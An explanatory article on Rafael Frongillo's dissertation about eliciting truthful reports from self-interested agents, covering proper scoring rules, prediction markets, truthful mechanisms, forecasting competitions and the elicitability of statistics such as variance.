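# Rafael Frongillo's dissertation "Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents"

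## What the dissertation set out to join: forecasts, markets and auctions

Rafael Frongillo submitted *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* as his doctoral dissertation in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2013. Christos Papadimitriou supervised it and chaired the committee, which also included Peter Bartlett and David Ahn. The dissertation is about elicitation, the design of payments that make truthful reporting the best choice for someone with private information. An agent is anyone who acts to maximise their own gain, and an agent's private information is called their "type". It might be a meteorologist's opinion about tomorrow's rain or the most a bidder would pay for a painting.

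Frongillo wanted to describe all the payment schemes that make honesty optimal, not just find one. By 2013, researchers on forecasting, prediction markets and auctions had each solved a version of this problem, using separate models and vocabularies. Frongillo's main result is a single theorem that covers all of these models. The dissertation opens with two parables in which a well-meaning person asks for the truth but uses a payment scheme that rewards something else.

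### Paying for a forecast

Marguerite oversees 23 weather stations in New York State. Her stationmasters earn the same salary whether their forecasts are good or bad, and some of them file the same forecast every day. So she ties half their pay to accuracy. Part of the daily score is $50 times the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast was a 70% chance of rain, this part is $35 if it rains and $15 if it doesn't.

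A stationmaster who thinks rain is 20% likely and honestly reports 0.2 earns $10 if it rains and $40 if it does not, for an expected $34. Reporting 0 earns nothing if it rains and $50 if it does not, for an expected $40, so lying pays better. If p is the forecaster's belief and r the report, the expected pay is 50[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. In the parable, nearly every station is soon forecasting rain with probability 0 or 1.

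Marguerite fixes this by deducting a squared error, 50(r − x)², where r is the reported probability of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The same stationmaster now expects to lose $8 by reporting 0.2 and $10 by reporting 0. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected loss is 50(r − p)² + 50p(1 − p). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r = p.

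Marguerite had a second problem with the bonus she offered for forecasting the number of inches of rain. At first she paid $30 for any figure within a tenth of an inch of the truth. Under that rule, the best report is the single most likely amount, which can be zero even when rain is more likely than not. Almost a third of the "100% chance of rain" forecasts she received came with a projection of no rainfall. Squared error helps here too, because it makes the average amount the best report. Frongillo adds that people have used all of Marguerite's scores in practice, including the bad ones.

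A scoring rule is a payment that depends on a reported forecast and on the outcome that follows. The rule is proper if an honest forecast maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this usual definition for general forecasts. Marguerite's first rule is improper, while her squared error is strictly proper.

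The real history also begins with weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and ended up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error, summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over occasions. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time scores 0.44, and always predicting no rain scores 0.60. The ten actual forecasts scored 0.19.

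I. J. Good followed in 1952 with a logarithmic score, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy noticed that proper scoring rules come from convex functions. In a letter to Martin Shubik at Yale, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman and wants him to give his real probabilities and run the experiments that the client would have thought worth their cost. The letter also mentions an error that Gleason had found in the case of two possible weather outcomes, which McCarthy never fully understood. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on "personal probabilities" gave the construction more explicitly, though in Frongillo's judgement still not with complete rigour. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy's characterisation covered finite sets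 of outcomes, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to a class of distributions on the real line, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007.

### Markets for opinions

A scoring rule gets an honest answer from one person, but statisticians have found no very satisfactory way to merge the answers of many people. A prediction market merges them through a price. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2007), Chen and Pennock give the example of a contract that pays $1 if an avian flu outbreak occurs in 2008. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% gains on average by buying below 30 cents and selling above, so the price comes to reflect something like a consensus. Such markets had a good record. Hanson reports in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) that the Iowa Electronic Market was more accurate than concurrent polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596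 comparisons.

But every trade needs someone on the other side. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they are uninformed, no one trades and the information stays private. Hanson solved this by letting people share a scoring rule in sequence. The market always shows a current forecast, which anyone may replace, and each trader is eventually paid the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. A trader cannot change the old score, so an honest report still has the highest expected payment for the same reason as before, at least for someone who reports only once. Under Marguerite's squared error, moving the forecast from 0.5 to a sincere 0.2 earns an expected $4.50. A patron covers the difference between the last score and the first, and Chen and Pennock treat this loss as the cost of gathering the information. They also showed how to run such a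 scheme as an automated trader that sells contracts at prices computed from the quantities already sold. The logarithmic version, which Hanson developed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), became standard and is known as LMSR.

### Dividing the rice

Marguerite wanted forecasts for their own sake, whereas an auctioneer wants to know what people would pay only to decide who gets the goods, and the bidders care about that decision. Frongillo's second parable is about this kind of problem, which is the subject of mechanism design.

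Ed wins a monthly shipment of 40 bushels of rice and gives it to a poor village. In April he asks each family what it needs. The requests add up to 80 bushels, so he halves them all. In May they add up to 160. He announces a limit of one bushel per family, and in June he finds a village full of families with no more than two members. In July he asks each family to state, in dollars, what each additional fifth of a bushel would be worth to it, and he distributes the rice to maximize the total stated value. Frongillo works through an example with three families and two bushels, or ten fifths. The last column shows the net charge to each family under a rule due to Edward Clarke.

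| Family | Value of each successive fifth | Fifths received | Worth to the family | Worth to the others if it stays away | Worth to the others if it takes part | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 for each of four, then nothing | 4 | $48 | $101 | $85 | $16 |
| B | $4 for each of ten | 1 | $4 | $132 | $129 | $3 |
| C | $34, 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | $81 | $72 | $52 | $20 |

Each family pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Without A, its four fifths would go to B, who values them at $4 each, so A pays $16. Without B, its one fifth would go to C as a sixth helping worth $3, so B pays $3. Without C, its five fifths would go to B at $4 each, so C pays $20.

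A family that pays this charge ends up with the value of its own rice, plus the value of everyone else's, minus a sum that its report cannot affect. Its interest is therefore the same as Ed's, and it can only hurt itself by giving him false numbers. Suppose B claims $6 for each fifth instead of $4. B then wins a second fifth from C, and the charge rises from $3 to $8. Two fifths are really worth $8 to B, so exaggerating reduces its gain from $1 to zero.

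(In the parable Ed first leaves out the sum for the absent family. He pays each family what the others' rice is worth, and goes home $1,542 poorer. The corrected version has the families work off their charges in his orchard. He also finds that his calculator cannot cope with the best allotment for a whole village, which is a real difficulty in the field. The scheme does not deal with families that split themselves up, either, and Frongillo leaves that problem alone.)

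A mechanism is a rule that turns reported valuations into an allocation and payments, and it is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting. The best-known example is the VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973). A designer who wants to maximize total value can always use it to find payments that make honesty optimal. For designers with other goals, Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that when a single number describes each agent's type, such payments exist if and only if reporting a higher number never reduces the agent's allocation. He also showed that the allocation rule then determines the payments, up to a constant that may depend on the other agents' reports.

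### Convex functions and their tangents

McCarthy's observation about forecasts also applies to rice. It involves convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment between any two of their points. One example is G(p) = −50p(1 − p), the score that an honest stationmaster with belief p expects under the squared error. It is 0 at p = 0, falls to −12.5 at p = 1/2 and rises back to 0 at p = 1.

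The curve's height is −8 at p = 0.2 and −12 at p = 0.4. The straight line joining its points at p = 0 and p = 0.4 has a height of −6 at p = 0.2, which is above the curve. McCarthy interpreted this gap in terms of free information. Suppose a free look at a barometer would leave the stationmaster believing in either no chance of rain or a 40% chance, each equally likely. Looking yields −6 on average, compared with −8 for not looking. Because the curve is convex, free information never makes an honest forecaster worse off on average.

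A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches a convex function at some point and never rises above it. At p = 0.2 the slope is −30 and the line is −2 − 30p; the curve exceeds it by 50(p − 0.2)², which is never negative. Where a curve is smooth, the tangent is the only such line, but at a corner there are many. Under Marguerite's first rule, the most a stationmaster could expect is the larger of 50p and 50(1 − p). Its graph is a V with its corner at p = 1/2, where every slope from −50 to 50 is a subgradient. Frongillo's theorem shows that every truthful scheme can be built from a convex function and a choice of its subgradients.

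### Why ask for every scheme

Squared error is enough for someone who only wants honest forecasts. Frongillo defends going further partly as a way to understand the mechanisms, since scoring rules and prediction markets do the same job in very different ways, and a full description of each makes it possible to compare them.

The more practical argument is that truthful schemes differ in what they pay for a wrong answer, which sometimes matters a good deal. Frongillo imagines a firm that must store m characters from an unfamiliar source at $1 per bit. The firm designs its code from an estimate of how often each character occurs, and a worse estimate means a longer file. It runs an LMSR market on those frequencies and multiplies the payouts by some factor α. The market uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes errors in proportion to the storage they add. With α equal to m, the firm's expected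 total cost does not depend on the market's final estimate, because the traders receive any storage savings from a better estimate and cover any extra cost from a worse one. With a smaller α, the firm keeps part of the savings and bears the same part of the extra cost. (Frongillo recommends a value between 0 and 1, but by the dissertation's formula anything between 0 and m would do.) A market built on squared error would also be truthful, but it would not give the firm this insurance.

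Characterising truthful mechanisms also helps researchers prove impossibility results. Finding the best allocation is often computationally infeasible, so they ask whether some truthful mechanism can at least come close. To prove that none can, they need to know what all the truthful mechanisms are. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that if agents can have any valuations, the only truthful mechanisms are VCG mechanisms with weights attached to the agents. Real problems usually restrict the valuations, and Frongillo hoped that characterisations for restricted cases would show the limits of feasible computation more precisely.

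Much of the dissertation is joint work. Frongillo developed the general theorem, its extension to summaries of a belief, and the chapter on mechanism design with Ian Kash. Jacob Abernethy also helped discover large parts of the results on particular kinds of summary. The chapter on eliciting averages draws on papers with Abernethy and on work then in progress with Mark Reid and Robert Williamson. The last chapter, on what market prices mean, adapts a paper with Reid and Nicolás Della Penna.

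The dissertation does not cover peer prediction, and its bibliography lists no work on it. Peer prediction handles reports that nobody can check by paying each person according to how their report compares with other people's. Marguerite can wait for the weather and score her stationmasters' reports against it. Frongillo studied reports without such a check only in later research.

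## One theorem for scoring rules and truthful mechanisms

Frongillo's general model builds on the simple way that both a stationmaster's expected pay and a family's gain from rice depend on private information. An agent has a type t, reports a type t′ that may differ from t, and receives a payoff A(t′)(t). The main requirement is that, for any fixed report, the payoff is an affine function of the true type, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Frongillo calls such an A an affine score.

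Expected scores meet this requirement because an expected score is the sum of each outcome's payment times its probability. Under Marguerite's squared error, a stationmaster who reports 0.2 loses $32 if it rains and $2 if it does not. If the stationmaster believes the probability of rain is p, the expected score is −32p − 2(1 − p), or −2 − 30p, which is a straight line in p.

In a mechanism, a type t is a list of values, one for each possible outcome. An agent who receives outcome o and pays c has utility t(o) − c. This is linear in t plus a constant, because t(o) is one entry of the list and c doesn't depend on t. The requirement therefore excludes no valuations. It can be restrictive if the designer describes types by a few parameters instead, because utility may depend nonlinearly on those parameters. Frongillo leaves that case to future work.

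An affine score is truthful if A(t′)(t) ≤ A(t)(t) for every pair of types, so that no lie beats the truth.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2.1 of the dissertation is that A is truthful exactly when there is a convex function G, and a choice of subgradient dG_t′ at each type t′, such that

A(t′)(t) = G(t′) + dG_t′(t − t′).

The right-hand side is the tangent to G at the reported type, evaluated at the true type. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent, and an honest agent receives G(t). Under Marguerite's squared error, where G(p) = −50p(1 − p), reporting 0.2 selects the tangent −2 − 30p and reporting 0 selects −50p. At a belief of 0.2, these tangents have heights −8 and −10, which match the expected losses found earlier. Reporting 0.5 selects a flat tangent, with height −12.5 at every belief.

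To prove the theorem, suppose first that A has this form. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so G(t′) + dG_t′(t − t′) ≤ G(t). The left side is the payoff from reporting t′. Since dG_t(t − t) is zero, the right side is the payoff from reporting honestly, so the agent can't gain by lying.

For the converse, suppose A is truthful and let G(t) be the most an agent of type t could get from any report. For each fixed report, the agent's payoff as a function of type is a straight line (or a plane, if types have several dimensions). G is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex. Since A is truthful, the best report is t itself, so G(t) = A(t)(t). The line for a report t′ therefore meets G at t′ and never rises above it, so it is tangent to G there and its slope is a subgradient. The formula in the theorem describes the line through (t′, G(t′)) with that slope.

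The set of types need not be convex, that is, it need not contain every weighted average of its members. G must be defined on those averages too, which is possible because the value of an affine function at an average is the average of its values. Frongillo took this step from Archer and Kleinberg's work on mechanisms, and much of the rest of the proof from Gneiting and Raftery's work on scoring rules. The model also allows a payoff of minus infinity for a wrong report. The logarithmic score requires this because it gives minus infinity to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens.

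A truthful scheme need not be strictly truthful. Marguerite's first rule was improper, yet its V-shaped curve belongs to a truthful scheme that treats every report below one half as 0 and every report above it as 1. Nobody gains by lying under this scheme, but a forecaster who believes 0.2 does just as well by reporting 0.4.

### What follows for scoring rules

With two outcomes, the theorem constructs a proper scoring rule from a convex function G on the probabilities from 0 to 1. The payment for reporting r is the height of the tangent to G at r, measured at 1 if it rains and at 0 if it does not. For G(r) = −50r(1 − r), the slope at r is 100r − 50, and the payments are −50(1 − r)² and −50r², which is Marguerite's squared error. For G(r) = r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r), the payments are log r and log(1 − r), which is Good's logarithmic score. For general outcomes, the construction becomes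 Gneiting and Raftery's formula, in which the score for report p and outcome o is G(p) + G_p(o) minus the average of G_p under p. Here G_p is a subgradient of G at p.

Their result assumed a convex set of possible beliefs, which excludes many familiar families. For instance, a client may know that an expert's belief is a normal distribution, but a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) show that ruling out the mixtures allows no new scoring rules, because any rule that is proper for the smaller set extends to one that is proper for the mixtures as well. If people only held beliefs in whole percentages, the possible scoring rules would be the same as if they could hold any percentage.

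Restricted sets of beliefs help separate experts who know something from those who don't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a client wants to hear only from forecasters who can improve on that figure. Under the truthful rule given by the curve G(p) = 100(p − 0.3)² − 0.5, a forecaster with nothing to add expects to lose 50 cents, while anyone whose belief is at least ten percentage points away from 30% expects to gain at least 50 cents. By Frongillo and Kash's result, any proper rule that attracts informed forecasters and repels uninformed ones must come from a convex curve that is high at the informed forecasters' beliefs and low at the uninformed ones'.

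### Menus, prices and monotonicity

A truthful mechanism for one agent amounts to a list of prices, with a single price p(o) for each outcome o. If two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, everyone who wanted that outcome would give the cheaper report. Truthfulness also requires the mechanism to choose an outcome that maximizes t(o) − p(o), the value of the outcome to an agent of type t minus its price. Economists call this the taxation principle. G(t) is the maximum surplus the agent can get at these prices.

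The simplest menu is one item at a posted price of 3, for which G(t) = max(0, t − 3). The slope of G is the allocation, so it is 0 (no item) below 3 and 1 (the item) above 3. At exactly 3, every slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, so the seller may break the tie with any lottery. A buyer who values the item at 5 but claims 2 gets the payoff on the flat tangent, which is 0 instead of 2. A buyer who values it at 2 but claims 5 gets the payoff on the line t − 3 and loses 1.

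Myerson's condition applies the same observation to any allocation rule f when a single number t describes the agent and the allocation is worth t × f(t). The slope of G is then f(t). The slopes of a convex function of one variable never decrease, and any non-decreasing function gives the slopes of some convex function. So payments that make f truthful exist exactly when f never decreases. G also determines those payments, because an honest agent's surplus, t × f(t) minus the payment, equals G(0) plus the area under f from 0 to t. The payment is therefore t × f(t) minus that area, up to a constant. For the posted price and a value of 5, this is 5 − 2 = 3.

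No payments would let a seller serve buyers who value an item at 5 but refuse those who value it at 7. A buyer who values it at 5 accepts only if getting the item costs at most 5 more than not getting it, and a buyer who values it at 7 declines only if it costs at least 7 more.

### Revenue equivalence and the shape of the type space

If the set of types is convex, the slopes of G determine G up to a constant. Two truthful mechanisms with the same allocation rule then have payments that differ only by a constant. This is revenue equivalence, which Myerson proved for single-item auctions.

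Gaps between types weaken the result. Frongillo and Kash give an example with three types, 0, 1 and 2, and slopes equal to the types. It can describe a seller who gives each buyer a number of units equal to the buyer's value per unit. If type 0 has a surplus of 0, type 1 can have any surplus from 0 to 1. If type 1's surplus is 0.5, type 2 can have any surplus from 1.5 to 2.5. Two units are worth 4 to type 2, so the seller can charge that buyer anything from 1.5 to 2.5 without changing how many units each buyer gets.

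The gap can be hard to see, as in an example Frongillo repeats from Heydenreich and colleagues. An agent needs some amount d of a good, between 0 and 1, and loses a dollar for every unit of shortfall. The mechanism supplies exactly what the agent asks for. Honesty is optimal under a flat fee, since asking for less only hurts the agent. It is also optimal at a price of a dollar per unit, because an agent who asks for less saves exactly as much as the shortfall costs. The two schemes have the same allocation rule but bring in different revenue. The possible demands fill an interval, but the valuations do not form a convex set, because the average of the valuations for demands of 0.3 and 0.4 has two kinks and no single demand produces a valuation with two kinks.

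### Building G directly

When an agent's type has several dimensions, "never decreasing" is no longer enough to guarantee that payments exist. In 1987 Rochet replaced it with cyclic monotonicity, which applies to every finite loop of types t₀, t₁, …, back to t₀. The difference at each step is the next type's value for the current type's allocation, minus the current type's own value for it. These differences must not sum to more than zero around any loop. The seller who serves 5 and refuses 7 violates this condition, because the loop from 5 to 7 and back gives 1 × 2 + 0 × (−2) = 2.

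Checking every loop is laborious, and several researchers found simpler conditions for special cases. They usually proved each one equivalent to cyclic monotonicity. In chapter 5, Frongillo instead constructs G and checks that it is convex with the right subgradients. If the types form a convex set, he can fix a starting type and add up the slopes along the straight line to any other type. This works when the allocation rule passes the loop test for every pair of types and the total does not depend on the path. The construction also gives the payments, whereas a proof through cyclic monotonicity may only show that they exist. According to Frongillo and Kash, the original proof of this condition, by Müller and colleagues, used the limiting behaviour of paths in a graph.

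The later version of their paper moves most of this to appendices and describes the contribution to mechanism design as modest. It gives a new proof, which the dissertation had only proposed, of Saks and Yu's theorem that checking pairs of types is enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the types form a convex set. It also gives a condition for revenue equivalence. The subgradients put a lower and an upper bound on the difference in G between any two types, and revenue equivalence holds exactly when the bounds coincide for every pair. Frongillo and Kash also show how to convert scoring rules into randomised mechanisms and back. For example, the logarithmic score becomes a lottery, with suitable prices, that picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the agent's value for it.

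### Is the theorem empty?

Frongillo concedes that the characterisation is "in some sense vacuous". The payoff from a given report, as a function of the agent's true type, must equal G at the reported type and never exceed G elsewhere. This payoff is affine, so once its value at the reported type is fixed, only its slope is free, and a slope that meets these conditions is by definition a subgradient of G. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of truthfulness, but Frongillo replies that it is still powerful because it lets researchers use the tools of convex analysis.

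The reply is most convincing where a known fact about convex functions, or a result from one field, yields a new result in another. For example, a function that is convex around every point of a convex set is convex on the whole set. Carroll had used an argument of this kind to show that a mechanism is truthful if no agent gains from a small lie. The theorem extends this result to scoring rules on convex sets of beliefs, which Frongillo and Kash say was new to the scoring rule literature.

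The theorem also covers problems that fit neither the scoring-rule nor the mechanism setting. Suppose a manager will choose one of several projects and asks an expert how likely each is to succeed. Only the chosen project will have a result to score. The expert's type is a table of conditional probabilities, so the usual characterisations do not apply, and Chen and Kash had to derive a new one in 2011. But the expected score is linear in the entries of the table, so Theorem 2.1 gives their answer directly. The manager must divide the part of the payment that rewards accuracy about a project by the probability of choosing it. A project with a one-in-ten chance of being chosen therefore needs stakes ten times as large as one that is certain to be chosen, and no payment can reward accuracy about a project that the manager will certainly reject.

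For ordinary mechanism design, the theorem's main benefit is shorter proofs. Frongillo and Kash say they introduce no significant new results about implementability or revenue equivalence there.

### One agent at a time

The model has only one agent. Frongillo argues that this loses no generality in principle, because a mechanism for many agents is truthful exactly when it is truthful for each agent with the others' reports held fixed. Each agent then faces its own menu, with a convex function that may depend on the others' reports.

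The theorem treats these menus separately, but real constraints link them. Suppose two bidders want one painting and each faces a posted price of 3. Both menus are truthful, but if both bidders value the painting at 5, the seller has promised it twice. If each bidder's price is instead the other's bid, only the higher bidder buys (apart from ties), and the result is Vickrey's auction. Both arrangements are truthful by Theorem 2.1, which does not distinguish the one the seller can always carry out. Frongillo mentions the same difficulty for groups of forecasters who must share a fixed budget whatever happens, and suggests extending the model to restrict which combinations of payoffs are possible. The later paper with Kash does not develop that extension.

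### Forecasting competitions

Frongillo's later work studies this problem in contests with a single prize. Usually, each entrant gets a quadratic score for every event, and the highest total wins. The score is proper, but entrants want to win the prize rather than maximize their expected score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win even though her forecast is exactly right. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1 instead. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle competition on college basketball admitted to skewing predictions.

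Witkowski and colleagues had proposed a truthful alternative called ELF, which holds a lottery for one point on each event and gives the prize to whoever collects the most points. With n forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning a point is 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between their own quadratic score and the average score of the others. These chances always add up to one, so exactly one forecaster wins each point, and each forecaster's chance rises linearly with their quadratic score, which is proper. In the example, Alice has about a 39% chance of winning the point if she is honest and 30% if she reports 1.

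ELF's weakness is that it needs many events before skill outweighs luck. With n forecasters, even a perfect one competing against hopeless ones wins each point with a probability of only 2/n. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of events ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n, improving on the earlier guarantee of n² log n.

They also showed that relaxing truthfulness slightly gives much better results. Their mechanism picks the winner at random, with each forecaster's probability proportional to e raised to η times their total score, for some small η. This method, called multiplicative weights, is standard in machine learning and has the same exponential form as the lottery that comes from the logarithmic score. When η is small, one event barely changes anyone's chance of winning, so that chance is nearly linear in the score for the event. For η below 1/4, any report more than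 4η from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the others do.

The table uses the bounds to calculate how many events are enough to choose, with 95% probability, a winner whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

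| Mechanism | Reports | Events for 100 forecasters | Events for 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Honest by assumption | 1,520 | 2,441 |
| ELF | Honesty is optimal | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0025 | Within 0.01 of beliefs | 166,000 | 258,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does no harm, since the number of events that multiplicative weights needs grows only with log n, and no mechanism can improve on that rate even with honest entrants. This is true of the rate of growth, but the constant is about a hundred times larger. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. At η = 0.0025, a forecaster who beat a rival by an average of 0.05 points per event would be only about 1.3 times as likely to win. A contest of that size would have to use a larger η, which weakens the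 guarantee of honesty, or accept a winner chosen almost at random.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024), which Frongillo co-wrote, shows that the best forecaster in an ordinary contest can have a reason to hedge by reporting more moderate beliefs than they hold, however many events there are. This is the opposite of Alice's temptation to exaggerate, and it refutes the folklore that the contest becomes honest if it has enough events. The paper also shows that two contestants will be approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about their opponent's skill and how the events will turn out.

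## Asking for a summary instead of the whole belief

An agent's complete type is often more than anyone needs to know, or more than the agent can report. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need a full probability distribution over tomorrow's rainfall, and a bidder for corn could hardly state a value for every possible quantity. Frongillo extends Theorem 2.1 in the third chapter to agents who report only a summary of their type.

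Frongillo calls such a summary a property. Formally, a property assigns each type the report or reports that count as correct for it. A report's level set is the set of types for which it is correct. A score elicits a property if, for every type, the reports with the highest expected payoff are exactly the correct ones.

The payment rule determines which property of a belief is best to report. Suppose a stationmaster sees a 90% chance of a dry day and a 10% chance of two inches of rain. Marguerite's bonus for coming within a tenth of an inch makes 0 the best report, while a payment based on squared error makes the mean, 0.2 inches, the best report. Between these two schemes, Marguerite tried a bonus that shrank as the relative error (the size of the error divided by the forecast) grew. A forecast of r inches then has an expected relative error of 0.9 + 0.1|r − 2|/r, which is lowest at r =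 2. Under that bonus, some stations forecast almost two inches of rain along with a 0% chance of rain.

### Reports that share a tangent

Under Theorem 2.1, an agent who reports a type is choosing a tangent to a convex function G. Theorem 3.2 extends this to properties. A score elicits a property if and only if its payoffs come from tangents to some convex G, with one tangent for each report, and each tangent touches G at exactly the types for which its report is correct. An elicitable property is therefore a choice of subgradients of a convex function, labeled by the reports.

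Suppose a client pays $50 for a correct yes-or-no answer to whether it will rain. G is the V-shaped curve from Marguerite's first rule. The line for "no" touches it at probabilities of rain from 0 to 1/2, and the line for "yes" touches it from 1/2 to 1. Both lines touch it at exactly 1/2, so either answer correctly summarizes that belief. The client could relabel the answers "umbrella" and "no umbrella" without changing the incentives.

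Like Theorem 2.1, this nearly restates the definition, and it doesn't list the elicitable properties. But some of its consequences are easy to check.

### Why no payment elicits the variance

Every level set of an elicitable property is therefore convex, meaning that if a report is best for two beliefs, it is also best for any mixture of them. The payoff from a fixed report is affine in the belief, so its value at a mixture is the weighted average of its values at the two beliefs. No other report does better at either belief, so none can do better at the mixture.

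Variance fails this test. If one person is certain that a quantity will be 0 and another is certain that it will be 1, both beliefs have a variance of 0. An even mixture of the two beliefs, which gives each value a probability of 1/2, has a variance of 1/4. But any payment that made "0" the best report for both people would also make it the best report for someone with the mixed belief, so no payment elicits variance directly.

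Passing the test is not enough to make a summary elicitable. Frongillo and Kash (2015) point out in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that the mode of a continuous quantity, such as rainfall, has convex level sets but is not elicitable. With finitely many outcomes, paying for a correct guess does elicit the mode. Marguerite's bonus for coming within a tenth of an inch elicits only an approximation of the mode of rainfall, because the best report is the centre of the interval most likely to contain the true amount.

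### How many numbers to ask for

A client who wants the variance can still get it indirectly. Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so the client can pay for reports of the mean and the mean of the square, using squared error for each, and compute the variance from them. Frongillo and Kash therefore ask how many numbers a client must elicit to compute a property. They call this the property's elicitation complexity, an idea they adapted from Lambert and colleagues.

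A summary can fail the convexity test and still be computed from a single reported number. The square of the mean fails because a belief certain of −1 and a belief certain of 1 both give 1, while an even mixture of the two gives 0. But a client can get it by asking for the mean and squaring the answer.

Without some restriction, every property would have a complexity of one, because a single real number can encode an entire distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by considering only identifiable reports, where the distributions that share a report can be described by linear equations in the probabilities, one for each number reported. For the mean, the equation is that the outcome minus the report is zero on average. The condition is natural because setting the derivative of a smooth expected loss to zero usually gives such equations.

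Under this restriction, the variance needs exactly two numbers when there are at least three possible outcomes. (For a coin, the probability of heads is enough.) If one number were enough, the beliefs behind a given report would be those satisfying a single linear equation, and all of them would have the same variance. Along a straight line through this set, the mean of the square changes at a constant rate. If the mean changed too, its square would change at a varying rate, and the variance could not stay constant. So the mean must be the same throughout the set, and so must the mean of the square. Fixing both takes two equations, so one number is not enough.

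Frongillo and Kash conjectured that an agent must report n numbers for a payment rule to elicit the nth central moment, which is the average nth power of the difference from the mean. Jia (2026) proved this in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, with help from OpenAI's Codex. Skewness takes three numbers and kurtosis takes four. Two equations are enough to identify the mean and the nth central moment together, however large n is, so eliciting a statistic can take far more numbers than identifying it takes equations.

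Some summaries require far fewer numbers than they seem to. Suppose a client wants the probability of the most likely of 100 outcomes. If each number requested must be elicitable by itself, as Lambert and colleagues required, the client needs 99 numbers. Frongillo and Kash show that two are enough if the forecaster reports them jointly. For example, the forecaster can name an outcome a and a probability r, and receive 2r − r² if a occurs and −r² if it does not. If the forecaster believes a has probability p, the expected payment is 2rp − r². The best r is p, which yields p², so the best outcome to name is the most likely one. A similar approach works for expected shortfall, a measure of the average loss in a bank's worst cases, which is not elicitable alone but requires only two numbers.

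These counts assume that the client observes one outcome. With two independent observations, a single reported number is enough to elicit the variance, because half the squared difference between the observations equals the variance on average. The client can score the report by its squared error against that figure. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies payments of this kind. The convexity test does not apply to these payments because the probability of a pair of observations is a product of two probabilities, so the expected payoff is no longer linear in the belief.

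### Which lists of numbers are elicitable

Frongillo left open which properties made up of several numbers, other than means, are elicitable. For a single number, Savage had a way to construct scores. To learn what a commodity is worth to someone, the designer sells them a little of it at every price up to the value they report. A buyer who understates the value misses purchases worth making, and one who overstates it has to buy some at more than it is worth to them. The designer can choose how much to sell at each price, and each choice gives a different score.

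In the corresponding formula, the rate at which the score changes with the report r is λ(r), the amount sold, times a term that depends only on the property and the outcome. The amount sold can't be negative. For the mean, the other term is the outcome minus r, and squared error corresponds to λ = 2. Frongillo showed that a similar formula holds when the report consists of several numbers, with a positive semidefinite matrix in place of λ, if the score and the property are smooth and the level sets are flat slices of the set of beliefs. He conjectured that this matrix is always the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of a convex function, as it is for means.

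Frongillo and Kash (2015) later showed in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that flat level sets do not guarantee that a property is elicitable. They also characterised two families of elicitable properties, means and ratios of means. The average rainfall on wet days, for example, is a ratio of means because it is expected rainfall divided by the probability of rain. Both families admit scores that do not split into a separate score for each number, and Frongillo and Kash conjectured that no others do, apart from relabelled versions of these. If they are right, a designer usually has much less freedom with several numbers than the matrix formula might suggest. *Open Problem* (Frongillo, Kash and Becker, 2016) still listed both basic questions, which statistics are elicitable and which losses elicit them, as unsolved beyond special cases.

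### Multiple-choice questions

Elicitable properties are fully characterized when there are only finitely many possible reports. They are exactly the properties whose level sets form a power diagram (Theorem 3.17). Lambert and Shoham found this result for beliefs, and Frongillo extended it to types in general.

A power diagram divides space into cells. Each cell has a point p, called its site, and a weight w. A point t belongs to the cell with the smallest value of |p − t|² − w. If the weights are equal, each point belongs to the cell of its nearest site. Raising a cell's weight enlarges the cell.

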